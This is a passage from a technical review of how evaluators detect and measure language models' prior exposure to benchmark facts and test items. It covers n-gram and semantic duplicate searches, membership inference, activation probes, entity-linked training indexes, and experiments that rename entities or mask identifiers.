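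When the training corpus is public, evaluators can also test this by counting documents. If a model chains facts, its accuracy should depend on how common each of the two facts is, especially the rarer one. If it relies on linked names, its accuracy should rise with the number of documents that mention the first and last entities together, even among questions whose separate facts are equally common. Retraining the model without those documents would give stronger evidence but take far more compute.

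Researchers with access to a model's internal representations can look for the bridge entity directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the bridge in one question with a representation of the same entity from a different fact. Once the model had learned to chain facts, it usually still answered correctly after this swap, whereas random noise in the same place lowered its accuracy. A model that had only linked the first and last names would not have used the bridge, so the noise should have had little effect. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on closed models, which top most leaderboards.

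Identifiers are the easiest of the three to isolate. An evaluator can run a query-writing test once as usual and once with the correct identifiers listed in the prompt. If a model scores much higher with the list, it had been losing marks for identifiers it did not remember. If its score barely changes, either it already knew the identifiers or its mistakes had other causes. Asking for the identifiers by themselves, as Bombieri and colleagues did, would show which. Masking the identifiers removes any help they gave.

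## Can exposure be detected from training data or model behaviour?

An evaluator can search a model's training data or look for signs in its behaviour to find out whether it has seen the facts behind a benchmark. Sainz and colleagues call these data-based and model-based methods. Researchers developed nearly all of them to detect leaked test questions, so a standard check can find nothing even when the training text contained every fact in the benchmark.

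### Matching runs of words

The most common check looks for runs of words that appear in both a test question and the training data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers flagged a question if it shared any run of 13 words (a 13-gram) with the training data. Shorter questions had to match in full. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4. It also warns that a small change in wording can hide a leaked question from this kind of search.

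With source exposure, the wording usually differs completely. Langlais and colleagues turned a Wikidata triple into the line "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary." Two questions that depend on this fact share very little with it:

| Question | Length | Longest run of words shared with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Of which country was Franz Liszt a citizen? | 8 words | "Franz Liszt" |
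| Of which country was the composer of the *Faust Symphony* a citizen? | 12 words | a single word, such as "country" |

A model that learned the line has the answer to the first question and one of the two facts needed for the second, but neither question comes close to matching the line. Including the reference answer in the search would lengthen the shared run to only three words, "Kingdom of Hungary". Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because a search for "Franz Liszt" would also return unrelated documents that name him, such as concert programmes.

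Word matching finds source exposure when a benchmark reprints its source. OpenAI's check flagged more than 90 percent of the examples in three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP. In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the source text but not the questions and answers. They found this reassuring because the model had gained "only background information", but the flags were a real warning for these tests, which are supposed to measure whether a model can get that information from the passage.

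Even a long match between a benchmark question and the training data may not give away the answer. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) compares 44,000 benchmark questions with a model's pretraining data. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, many matches came from the passage, which is the same whichever answer is right.

### Searching by meaning

Evaluators can also search for texts that mean the same thing in different words. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

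cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 means the texts are very similar. Two texts can score highly just because they share a topic, so a person or a language model has to judge the closest matches.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates. These are training examples that differ in wording from a test problem but would teach a model how to solve it. One exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing. To find such duplicates, they embedded 1 percent of the model's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

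For each problem, the researchers took up to 100 of the closest matches from each training dataset. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge every pair and Gemini 3 Pro to recheck those flagged as duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP. Had they checked only the closest match, they would have found duplicates for 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems.

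Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds. They searched only a small part of the pretraining data, and the first judge missed 30.4 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But a judge that wrongly accepts a few pairs can also push the figures up. If it wrongly accepts a share *f* of pairs, independently, the chance of at least one error in 100 pairs is

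1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰

which is 63 percent when *f* is only 1 percent. On CodeForces, the first judge accepted none of the pairs that people had labelled as unrelated or only loosely related. That is encouraging, but there were only 23 pairs of each kind, too few to rule out an error rate of 1 percent. The 75.9 percent figure therefore depends on how many errors the second judge caught.

The researchers then applied the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data. The table gives the percentage of the confirmed duplicate pairs that each filter would have removed.

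| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5 percent. The comparison may somewhat understate how much the filters can catch, because the Olmo team had already cleaned the data and may have removed the easiest duplicates to detect. It still shows that a model can pass every standard check even if it has trained on many equivalent problems.

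### What equivalent problems do to a score

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues used MuSR, a benchmark of invented murder mysteries in which the model must name the killer. They wrote new versions of half the mysteries, with different stories but the same essential reasoning, and trained Olmo 3 on these versions and worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, both on the mysteries they rewrote and on the ones they held out. Training on the most similar texts in the corpus that were not duplicates left accuracy at 65 to 69 percent.

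A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Among the 0.1 percent of training examples that most closely matched each MBPP problem, about 40 percent were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). The researchers added rewritten mysteries to a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples at that rate for each test problem and trained three models on it for ten passes. The table shows their advantage, in percentage points, over the same models trained on clean data.

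| Model | Mysteries with duplicates | Held-out mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The gains of 10 to 11 points on held-out mysteries are the more important result, because removing every duplicated question from the test would not remove this advantage. The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. After five passes there was no difference on the held-out mysteries, and the later gap arose partly because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. The amount of duplication was also realistic only for each mystery taken separately. Because 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5 percent of the training examples. The effect also depends on the benchmark. Training on rewritten versions of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, gave no clear gain, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy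 by almost 9 points.

This study is about equivalent tasks, not background facts. The line about Liszt does not set a task, so a model that has learned it has not practised finding his citizenship in a document or writing a query for it. The murders in MuSR are fictional, so memory of real people and places cannot explain the gains. The study therefore gives no basis for using the 75.9 percent to estimate how common source exposure is, or the 10 to 11 points to estimate its effect.

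The search method carries over, but the judge has to decide whether a passage states the fact rather than whether a training example sets the same task. Gu and colleagues did this for SQuAD when they matched its answers to nanochat's training documents. The gains on held-out items are also a warning for benchmarks written from templates. One template can produce thousands of nearly identical questions, so a model trained on some of them may do better on the rest, even those about people it has never read about.

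### Asking the model for missing text

Without access to the training data, an evaluator can test whether a model produces text that it could hardly produce without having seen it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a strict version, a continuation test that lets the model keep writing after its answer. The output counts as a match only if it includes the question, the reference answer and any options or accompanying text. Text from the prompt does not count.

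ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced almost all of HumanEval and 34.6 percent of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced none of GPQA. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8 percent of HumanEval, and both MiMo and ERNIE copied a misspelling, "examble", from the original file. These results are hard to explain unless ERNIE and MiMo had trained on the test items.

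The test is less reliable when the items resemble each other. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it. Each of the four models produced 12.6 to 14.4 percent of WinoGrande, including the two with few matches elsewhere, and the researchers do not count these as leaks. Questions written from a template cause the same problem. After a few examples about composers, a model could write "Of which country was Frédéric Chopin a citizen?" with the correct answer and match a test item by chance.

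A low reproduction rate is weak evidence that a benchmark did not leak. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval, but with more tests and rewritten reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1 percent of HumanEval+, probably because the model had memorised HumanEval's original solutions.

An evaluator could adapt the test to detect source exposure by prompting the model with text from the source and checking whether it reproduces the source's layout. In Common Corpus, the translations of each Wikidata entry follow one another in separate blocks. A model that continued an English entry with the same statements in one language after another, in that format, had probably trained on this collection or a copy of it. Completing "Franz Liszt country of citizenship" with "Kingdom of Hungary" would prove little, because the model could have learned that fact from any biography of Liszt.

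*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a different test, in which the evaluator hides part of a benchmark question and asks the model to fill it in. The researchers tested six models on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In one task, they told the model the correct answer, hid one of the wrong options and asked for its original text. In the other, they removed the longest content word from the question. They flagged a question if the model recovered at least half the words of the hidden option or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5 percent of the questions, compared with 13.8 percent when they searched the web for matching runs of eight words and the correct answer.

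The much higher figure is poor evidence of memorisation, because a model can often infer missing text. In MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, for example, the four options are the four combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", so a model given three can infer the fourth. The researchers assumed that a random guess at a missing word would almost never be right, but a language model predicts a word that fits the sentence. They needed a control set of similar questions that the models could not have seen.

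DeepSeek-R1's result is also odd, because it never recovered a hidden option or missing word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6 percent. The researchers interpret this as memory of fragments. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program misread its long replies. That could also explain why, in another part of the study, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2 percent on ordinary MMLU questions, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

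An older version of the same model can serve as a control. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two models on Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out computer tasks and hidden tests check their work. Kimi-K3.1-Pro worked on 63 tasks, and on nine of them it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. If the rules had been easy to guess from the instructions, Kimi-K3 would probably have stated more of them, although the newer model may also be better at guessing.

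### Comparing likelihoods

A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. Membership inference uses this to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. The main difficulty is that predictable text also gets a high probability, even if the model never trained on it.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) cites results from models whose training data included test questions that researchers had inserted once or twice. Six likelihood-based methods had an AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen inserted question above one that was left out, of between 46 and 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. If they can't detect complete questions inserted once or twice, they are unlikely to detect a fact that the training text stated once in other words.

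A more rigorous test, which Braun credits to Oren and colleagues, compares the original order of a benchmark's items with shuffled orders. If the order of the items is arbitrary and the model never saw the file, the original order should be no more probable than any other. The evaluator computes the probability of the whole list in its original order and in *B* random orders, and then calculates

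p = (1 + number of random orders at least as probable as the original) / (1 + B)

If the model assigns a lower probability to each of 99 random orders than to the original order, *p* is 0.01. This would be strong evidence that the model trained on the file.

The test would not provide evidence about facts that the model saw elsewhere, because it misses items that were reworded, reformatted or seen one at a time. A fact about Liszt, for example, can come from thousands of separate pages. The test is also hard to apply to a knowledge base, because statements about a person often have a natural order, such as birth before death. A model could therefore assign a higher probability to the original order of an entry it had never seen.

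### Probing activations

Braun's own method, from August 2026, looks for traces of exposure inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. An evaluator can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to distinguish items the model may have seen from items it has not. If the probe succeeds, the model may represent familiar items differently.

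A probe will use any difference between the text a model has seen and the text it hasn't. WikiMIA, a widely used test for membership inference, compares older Wikipedia text with text written after a model's cutoff. Braun trained a classifier that separated the two sets with about 86 percent accuracy without access to the model under test. A probe that does well on WikiMIA may therefore have detected only the change in topics.

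To correct for such differences, Braun splits the unseen items into two groups and measures how well a probe can separate them at each layer. Neither group was in the training data, so this gives a baseline. The test statistic is

T = Σ wₗ (Aₗ − Bₗ)

where *Aₗ* is the probe's accuracy at layer *l* on the suspect and unseen items, and *Bₗ* is the baseline accuracy at the same layer. The weights *wₗ* add up to zero, so *T* depends on how accuracy changes from layer to layer rather than on its overall level.

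Braun first tried the method on two Pythia models and text from the Pile, the corpus used to train them. Braun detected no exposure in any of the four comparisons, with *p* between 0.94 and 1.00. This was expected because the models had seen most of the text only about once. The harder test used a model whose developers had inserted randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, into its training data either 7 or 50 times.

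| Copies of each question | Text the probe covered | Original p | p with baseline uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The only significant result came from the model with fewer copies, although more copies should leave a stronger trace. Braun found that the baseline varied considerably depending on how the unseen items were split. Allowing for that variation raised *p* from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion from the result.

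The method thus failed to detect questions that a model had seen 50 times, so a negative result does not rule out exposure. Braun has proposed training a model on source documents without the questions, which would test source exposure directly, but has not yet run the experiment. To use the method on a knowledge-base benchmark, an evaluator would also need unseen facts that resemble the seen ones in every other way. Facts newer than the training cutoff would not work because they also differ from the seen ones in date, which is the same problem that WikiMIA has.

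### Tracing an entity through the training text

The most direct evidence of source exposure is a training passage that states the fact. Searching for names is an unreliable way to find such a passage. For example, "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York or its American football team, the Buffalo Bills, and an article may call the team "the Bills" or "the team".

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by labelling mentions throughout English Wikipedia with Wikidata identifiers, such as Q221626 for the team and Q40435 for the city. It combines three kinds of evidence. Wikipedia's own links are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article. An entity-linking program finds more names and uses context to decide what each refers to. A coreference program connects phrases such as "the team" or "he" to the names they stand for.

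The resulting index covers 10.5 million passages and about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. Gottesman and colleagues also trained 12 models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text and recorded when each passage appeared in each model's training. An evaluator can therefore look up every passage about an entity that one of these models was trained on, and when.

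To test the index, the researchers retrieved passages about 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. At least 97 percent did, however many passages they retrieved. That share fell to 84 percent when they searched by exact name, and to 27 percent when the search ignored capitalization and included alternative names.

To check the Liszt fact, an evaluator would look for passages labelled with both Q41309 (Liszt) and Q171150 (the Kingdom of Hungary). These would include passages that call him only "the composer", which a search for his name would miss. Oji and colleagues suspected that models learn facts from such indirect mentions too. A benchmark builder could also use the index to apply SOCRATES's co-occurrence filter to a model's real training text instead of a stand-in.

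The labels identify the entities in a passage but not the relation between them. A passage with identifiers for both Liszt and Hungary might state his citizenship or only describe a concert he gave there. The 97 percent therefore refers to finding the right entity, not the right fact. A judge or a relation-extraction program, like the one Joo and colleagues used, still has to check whether the passage states the fact.

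Even without that check, the counts are useful. Gottesman and colleagues tested one of their billion-parameter models on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The number of passages that mentioned both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one, and better than Wikipedia page views. An evaluator with such counts can rely much less on a subject's apparent fame to estimate how familiar a fact is.

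A high count does not guarantee that the model remembers the fact. When the researchers tested a model every 20,000 training steps, it had learned a larger share of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, but had also forgotten a larger share of the frequent ones. They could not fully explain this.

LMEnt covers only Wikipedia and models much smaller than those on most leaderboards. Labelling its 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight powerful graphics processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take almost four years, so a large open corpus would need many more machines or a faster method. The labels would also be less complete, because most web pages lack links like Wikipedia's. Outsiders cannot build such an index for closed models.

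### Did exposure change the score?

Finding a fact in the training text does not show that it changed the model's score. Braun cites Magar and Schwartz, who found that models can memorise an item without exploiting it. In a reading test, for example, a model might have memorised Liszt's citizenship and still take the answer from the document.

To see whether exposure affected GPT-3's scores, OpenAI's researchers compared its score on each whole benchmark with its score on the questions their check had not flagged. The difference was negligible on most benchmarks. They could not make a useful comparison for QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP because the check had flagged almost every question. This will often be a problem with benchmarks built from Wikipedia.

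GPT-3's results on PIQA come close to measuring source exposure. OpenAI had collected the model's training data before PIQA came out, so the test questions could not have leaked, but the data included some of the web pages that people had used to write them. OpenAI's overlap check flagged 29 percent of the questions, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the rest than on the whole test. It must therefore have scored about 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others, since 3 / 0.29 is roughly 10.

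A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, even though a small model can memorise much less. The researchers therefore suspected that the flagged questions were easier, although they could not prove it. Evaluators can use the same control on knowledge-base benchmarks. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar facts is just as large in a model too small to remember many of them, memory is probably not the main cause.

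Experiments by Oji and colleagues and by Spiesberger and colleagues show that retraining gives stronger evidence. LMEnt would make it more practical to remove a subject from the pretraining data and then supply a document about it at test time, because its index can find even passages that call Liszt only "he", and its smallest model takes little compute to retrain. The main obstacle is that such small models may read too poorly for evaluators to learn much from them about the models on today's leaderboards.

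## Does renaming people, places and identifiers isolate reasoning?

Retraining is expensive, and outsiders cannot retrain a closed model at all. Changing the test is cheaper. In a biography of Liszt, an evaluator could replace his name with "Tobin Marsk" and the Kingdom of Hungary with "Velland", then ask for Marsk's citizenship. The text still states the answer, but the model has never read about Marsk.

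The evaluator runs both versions and compares the original score, O, with the renamed score, R. Researchers often treat the whole difference as the contribution of memory, but it has two parts:

O − R = M + C

M is the help from memory that renaming removed. C is the effect of everything else that changed, such as a lost clue, an awkward name or a stricter grader. Renaming isolates reasoning only if C is zero and the model's memory no longer helps it on the renamed version.

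### Masked codes in Wikidata queries

Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, asked eleven open models to turn English questions into Wikidata queries. They wrote three prompts for each question. For "Who developed Skype?" the prompts differed as follows:

| Prompt | Database named | Codes supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Wikidata | none |
| With codes | Wikidata | `wd:Q40984` is Skype, `wdt:P178` is developer |
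| Masked | an unnamed knowledge graph | `kg:6211` is Skype, `kg:1548` is developer |

When the prompt supplies the Wikidata codes, a correct query is `SELECT ?x WHERE { wd:Q40984 wdt:P178 ?x }`. In the masked version, the model should write `kg:6211 kg:1548 ?x` between the braces, and a program later turns the random numbers back into Wikidata codes. Both prompts seem to contain everything the query needs, so a lower score on the masked version suggests that the model had relied on its memory of Wikidata.

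These are the shares of correct answers on QALD-9-plus, a popular set of questions, for the six models that did best with codes:

| Model | Question only | With codes | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

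The masks also hid which codes were things and which were relations. In Wikidata queries, `wd:` marks a thing and `wdt:` marks a relation, but the masked prompt uses `kg:` for both, so a model has to guess whether "developer" is a relation or an occupation. It also has to guess whether the link runs from Skype to its developer or the other way round. Someone who knows Wikidata knows that P178 runs from the product to the developer, which is a kind of memory, but of the database's conventions rather than of Skype.

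Results on a second benchmark, MCWQ, are hard to explain mainly by memorisation. Gashkov and colleagues chose MCWQ because researchers rarely use it, so models should have memorised less of it and lost less from masking. But masking eliminated nearly all the correct answers. Qwen 2.5 72B got 24 of 155 questions right with codes, and no model got more than two right with masks. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword 140 of the questions, in case clumsy English was the problem. On these, Llama 3.3 70B got 20 right with codes, but all eleven models scored zero with masks.

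MCWQ questions often combine several conditions, so confusion between things and relations could do more damage there. Rewording the English would not fix that.

Gashkov and colleagues also report that some queries contained Wikidata codes even though the prompt had supplied only masks, and they take this as strong evidence of memorisation. Their error table gives a rate of 0.32 for Mistral-Large on QALD-9-plus. This seems to be a share of the model's 1,391 queries from all three prompts, since the table's rate of invalid queries, 0.05, matches that total. Only 460 of those queries had masks, so about 97 percent of the masked queries must have contained Wikidata codes. If Mistral-Large had written those codes from memory, it should have scored close to the 0.06 it got from the question alone, but it scored 0.46 with masks.

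More likely, the researchers counted the codes after their program had converted the masks back. One of their published examples fits this, as it pairs a made-up label, `kg:is_mass`, with the correct Wikidata code for mass. The error table shows very few Wikidata codes for most models on MCWQ. If the conversion failed on that benchmark, that alone could explain the zeros. The code and data are public, so other researchers can check.

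### The same table under other names

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, applied renaming to data cleaning, the job of finding faulty cells in a table and repairing them. Their protocol, CoRE, compares four versions of a public benchmark table:

| Version | Names in the table |
|---|---|
| Original | Those in the benchmark |
| Fresh | Real ones, in records from outside the benchmark |
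| Word names | Invented names made of English words |
| Syllable names | Invented names made of meaningless syllables, such as "Drikel Jouiou" |

The two renamed versions keep the original's rows, the positions of its errors and every value that does not identify an entity. Yang and colleagues tested eight language models, giving each model 20 rows at a time. In the Movies benchmark, some cells contain the value from the review site Rotten Tomatoes where the answer key has the one from IMDb, a film database. The table shows how many faulty cells DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired in three of the columns.

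| Column | Faulty cells | Original | Fresh | Word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 190 | 78 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Year | 190 | 173 | 183 | 35 | 25 |
| Number of ratings | 768 (fresh: 1,000) | 2 | 26 | 24 | 90 |

For the identifier, the model had to replace a Rotten Tomatoes label such as `american_ultra` with the film's IMDb code, tt3316948. The renamed films have random codes that can't be inferred from the table, so even a perfect reasoner would score zero. The 78 correct codes for real films are good evidence of memory, but the drop to zero on renamed films isn't evidence of how well the model reasons.

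The year column looks like a fairer test because its faulty cells are identical in the original and renamed tables. Each faulty cell lists three consecutive years, such as "2014 2015 2016", and the cleaner has to keep the right one. Accuracy fell from 91 percent on the original table to 18 percent with word names and 13 percent with syllable names. The other three commercial models got 171 to 176 years right on the original and 24 to 48 on the renamed tables.

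The drop on the renamed tables shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had used its knowledge of films to choose among the three years. It doesn't show that these models can't reason, because the prompt doesn't specify which year to keep. The middle year is right in 167 of the 190 cells, so a model with no more reasoning ability could have scored 88 percent by always choosing it. Random choice would have scored about 33 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 13 percent because it mostly chose the first year.

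The repair in the last column is removing commas from large numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this more often with syllable names than with real ones, although the numbers were the same. All 90 repairs came from seven of the 50 prompts. A model's behaviour can evidently change between prompts for reasons unrelated to memory.

The advantage on real names seems to come from knowing the films and hospitals, not from having memorised the benchmark. All four commercial models did better on fresh records than on the original ones. Their repair scores for names and other identifying values, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.09 to 0.25 higher in Movies and 0.03 to 0.07 higher in Hospital, a table of US hospitals. Yang and colleagues also showed models ten consecutive rows and asked for the next. On Hospital, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly gave 47 percent of the cells that did not appear in those ten rows, but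 only 2.1 percent once the researchers excluded cells that simple patterns could predict. The highest score for any model on any table in this test was 8.5 percent after that exclusion. The researchers did not run the test on the other three commercial models.

### What the hospital names add

In the Hospital dataset, nearly every error replaces a character with an "x". For the columns that name or locate a hospital, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's repair score (F1, maximum 1) fell from 0.88 on the original to 0.50 with word names and 0.16 with syllable names. With syllable names, the model still found most of the errors, and its score for detection alone was 0.73.

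Even a perfect reasoner would have lost points here because, with syllable names, 97 of the 219 errors were in numbers that renaming had made random, such as telephone numbers. A cleaner that repaired every other error and left those numbers unchanged would score about 0.72. GPT-6.1-Sol came fairly close, with 0.62.

GPT-6.1-Sol did so well because Yang and colleagues had built all the names from 24 syllables. That small vocabulary made it possible to restore 95 of the damaged names with certainty. GPT-6.1-Sol restored 74 of them, while the other commercial models restored 8 to 12. This is impressive reasoning from the table, but it relies on a pattern that exists only because of how the researchers made the names.

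CoRE also tests Baran, a conventional repair program that learns from the table, with its Wikipedia component turned off so that it has no outside knowledge of hospitals. Given 20 labelled example rows and the positions of the errors, Baran scored between 0.27 and 0.32 on all four versions, so renaming hardly changed the difficulty for a method without outside knowledge. With the same help, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.97 on the original and 0.75 with syllable names. Renaming therefore lowered its score by 0.22, compared with 0.72 under the plain prompt, which means that much of the larger loss came from missing information that examples and error positions could supply.

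In a third benchmark, Beers, every faulty cell contains the information needed to fix it. For example, a model might have to split "San Francisco CA" into city and state. Seven of the eight models had no significant drop in performance on Beers when the names were replaced with syllables.

### When the familiar fact is the wrong one

Memory can also lower a score. Yang and colleagues gave 57 well-known films the wrong director in both the table and the answer key. For *Taken*, they replaced Pierre Morel with Stanley Kubrick, and the cleaner was supposed to leave Kubrick in place.

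| Model | Standard prompt | Told to trust the table |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 53 | 0 |

Each number is the count of films for which the model restored the real director. When the same rows had invented film titles, the models sometimes changed the director, but never to the real one.

The first column is not clearly a failure, since someone who asks a model to clean a film table would probably want to know that Kubrick did not direct *Taken*. In the second column, the models broke an explicit instruction. The result also means that M can be negative, because renaming a table like this would raise the score. Memory could also help a lot on some cells and hurt a lot on others, leaving only a small overall difference between O and R.

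### Renaming inside documents

Reading tests are closer to the Liszt example. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten versions with new names for people and places and new numbers and dates. Hand-written rules kept the texts consistent, so events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals.

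The losses were much smaller than in the film table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models scored significantly lower, by 6.5 to 8.1 points. But only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of their wrong answers to the renamed versions of these questions matched the real-world answer, so the models seldom just repeated the original answer.

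Some questions have the same answer in both versions. If strange names made the whole text harder to read, scores on these questions should have fallen too, but only three models dropped significantly, which is some evidence that C is small. However, scores also fell on questions that only required copying a stated fact that had changed. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on those and 8.0 on the reasoning questions, so the loss from renaming was not specific to reasoning.

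Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names. Accuracy fell until about half the names had been replaced, then partly recovered. A half-renamed text contains false claims about real people, so it tests how a model handles contradictions as well as how it reads.

Automatic renaming can do far more damage. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, were interested in privacy, not memorisation. They used software to replace names in eleven benchmarks with labels such as `<LOC>-1`, and some of the resulting questions no longer made sense:

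- A question about solar eclipses had labels in place of the Earth and the Sun, so the model could not tell which body blocked which.
- A question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science no longer mentioned Europe.
- In a medical question, labels replaced three of the four answer options. The model chose option A and got full marks, although the published answer is C.

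The biggest loss was on RGB, a test of reading retrieved documents, where GPT-4o mini fell from 0.80 to 0.32. Incomplete renaming could have contributed to this drop, so it doesn't prove that the model had been answering from memory. The software missed about 9 percent of names, and an RGB item has 35 different names on average, so it would miss about three per item. A name could then be replaced with a label in the question but not in the document, or the reverse.

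Replacing names with labels does not always lower a model's score. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 both with and without labels on MuSR, the benchmark of invented murder mysteries, whose items mention names 67 times on average. The characters are fictional, so the model had no prior knowledge of them for the labels to hide. It did need to tell them apart, and its score fell to 0.52 when Deußer and colleagues replaced every name with the same blank.

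On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, four of the five models improved when labels replaced the real names. Deußer and colleagues suggest that the names had prompted false associations.

### Asking for the original names

Dong, An and colleagues (2025) built AnonyRAG, introduced in *Youtu-GraphRAG*, to stop models from answering retrieval questions from memory. It has 1,397 questions about four novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch*, and replaces names in both the questions and the text with codes such as `PERSON#200` for Queequeg. Without documents, DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 8.2 percent of the English questions and 9.6 percent of the Chinese ones, compared with 53.7 percent on HotpotQA.

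But 1,103 of the questions require the model to work out the original names. The documents contain only the codes, so the model has to recognise the novel from its plot and remember who is who. These questions therefore reward the memory that the codes were supposed to block. Ordinary retrieval raised DeepSeek-V3's English score to 43.0 percent, but part of the gain may have come from passages that made the book easier to recognise.

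Dong and colleagues also tried to limit the model's reliance on memory by changing the instructions instead of the names. On 2WikiMultihopQA, DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary retrieval scored 70.3 percent when it was allowed to fall back on its own knowledge, and 38.9 percent when it was told to refuse if the documents were insufficient. This method avoids the problems of renaming, but a cautious model may refuse even when the documents contain the answer.

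### Models that never learned the names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced names in the training text instead of the test. They trained pairs of small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on the same text, keeping the real names for one model and substituting placeholders such as `PERSON184` for the other. They left numbers and dates unchanged, and their software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names.

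They also varied the share of detected names that they replaced. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average scores on factual questions were:

| Names replaced | Without a passage | With a passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 |
| Half | 20.9 | 44.5 |
| Three-quarters | 9.0 | 47.3 |
| All | 2.9 | 48.1 |

A model can therefore lose nearly all its memory of named things and still answer from a passage at least as well as before. This suggests that good reading doesn't depend on familiar names. It also suggests that standard models do worse on renamed tests partly because they had little practice with placeholders in training.

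The result seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that nanochat scored 4 to 6 points higher on facts its training text supported, even when given the right passage. But the placeholders may have made the task easier. Cohen and colleagues also used them in the test passages, and the model treats each one as a single token, so it can answer by copying one token instead of the several that a real name usually takes.

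One of their control experiments supports this suspicion. They trained another model on text in which they swapped each name for a random name of the same type, which also breaks the link between names and facts. On Natural Questions with retrieved passages, the standard model scored 35.7, the model with swapped names 38.1 and the model with placeholders 44.9. Breaking the link without placeholders gave only about a quarter of the placeholder model's gain, although random swaps also make the text less coherent.

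Testing the placeholder model on ordinary text would help settle this. Cohen and colleagues report such a test, in which the score on the fact-checking benchmark FEVER fell from 93.8 to 89.6. But the test's figures are hard to match to any model in their main results. The tested model scored 69.2 on CommonsenseQA with placeholders, while the best placeholder model in the main results scored 48.3.

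### Measuring the cost of new names

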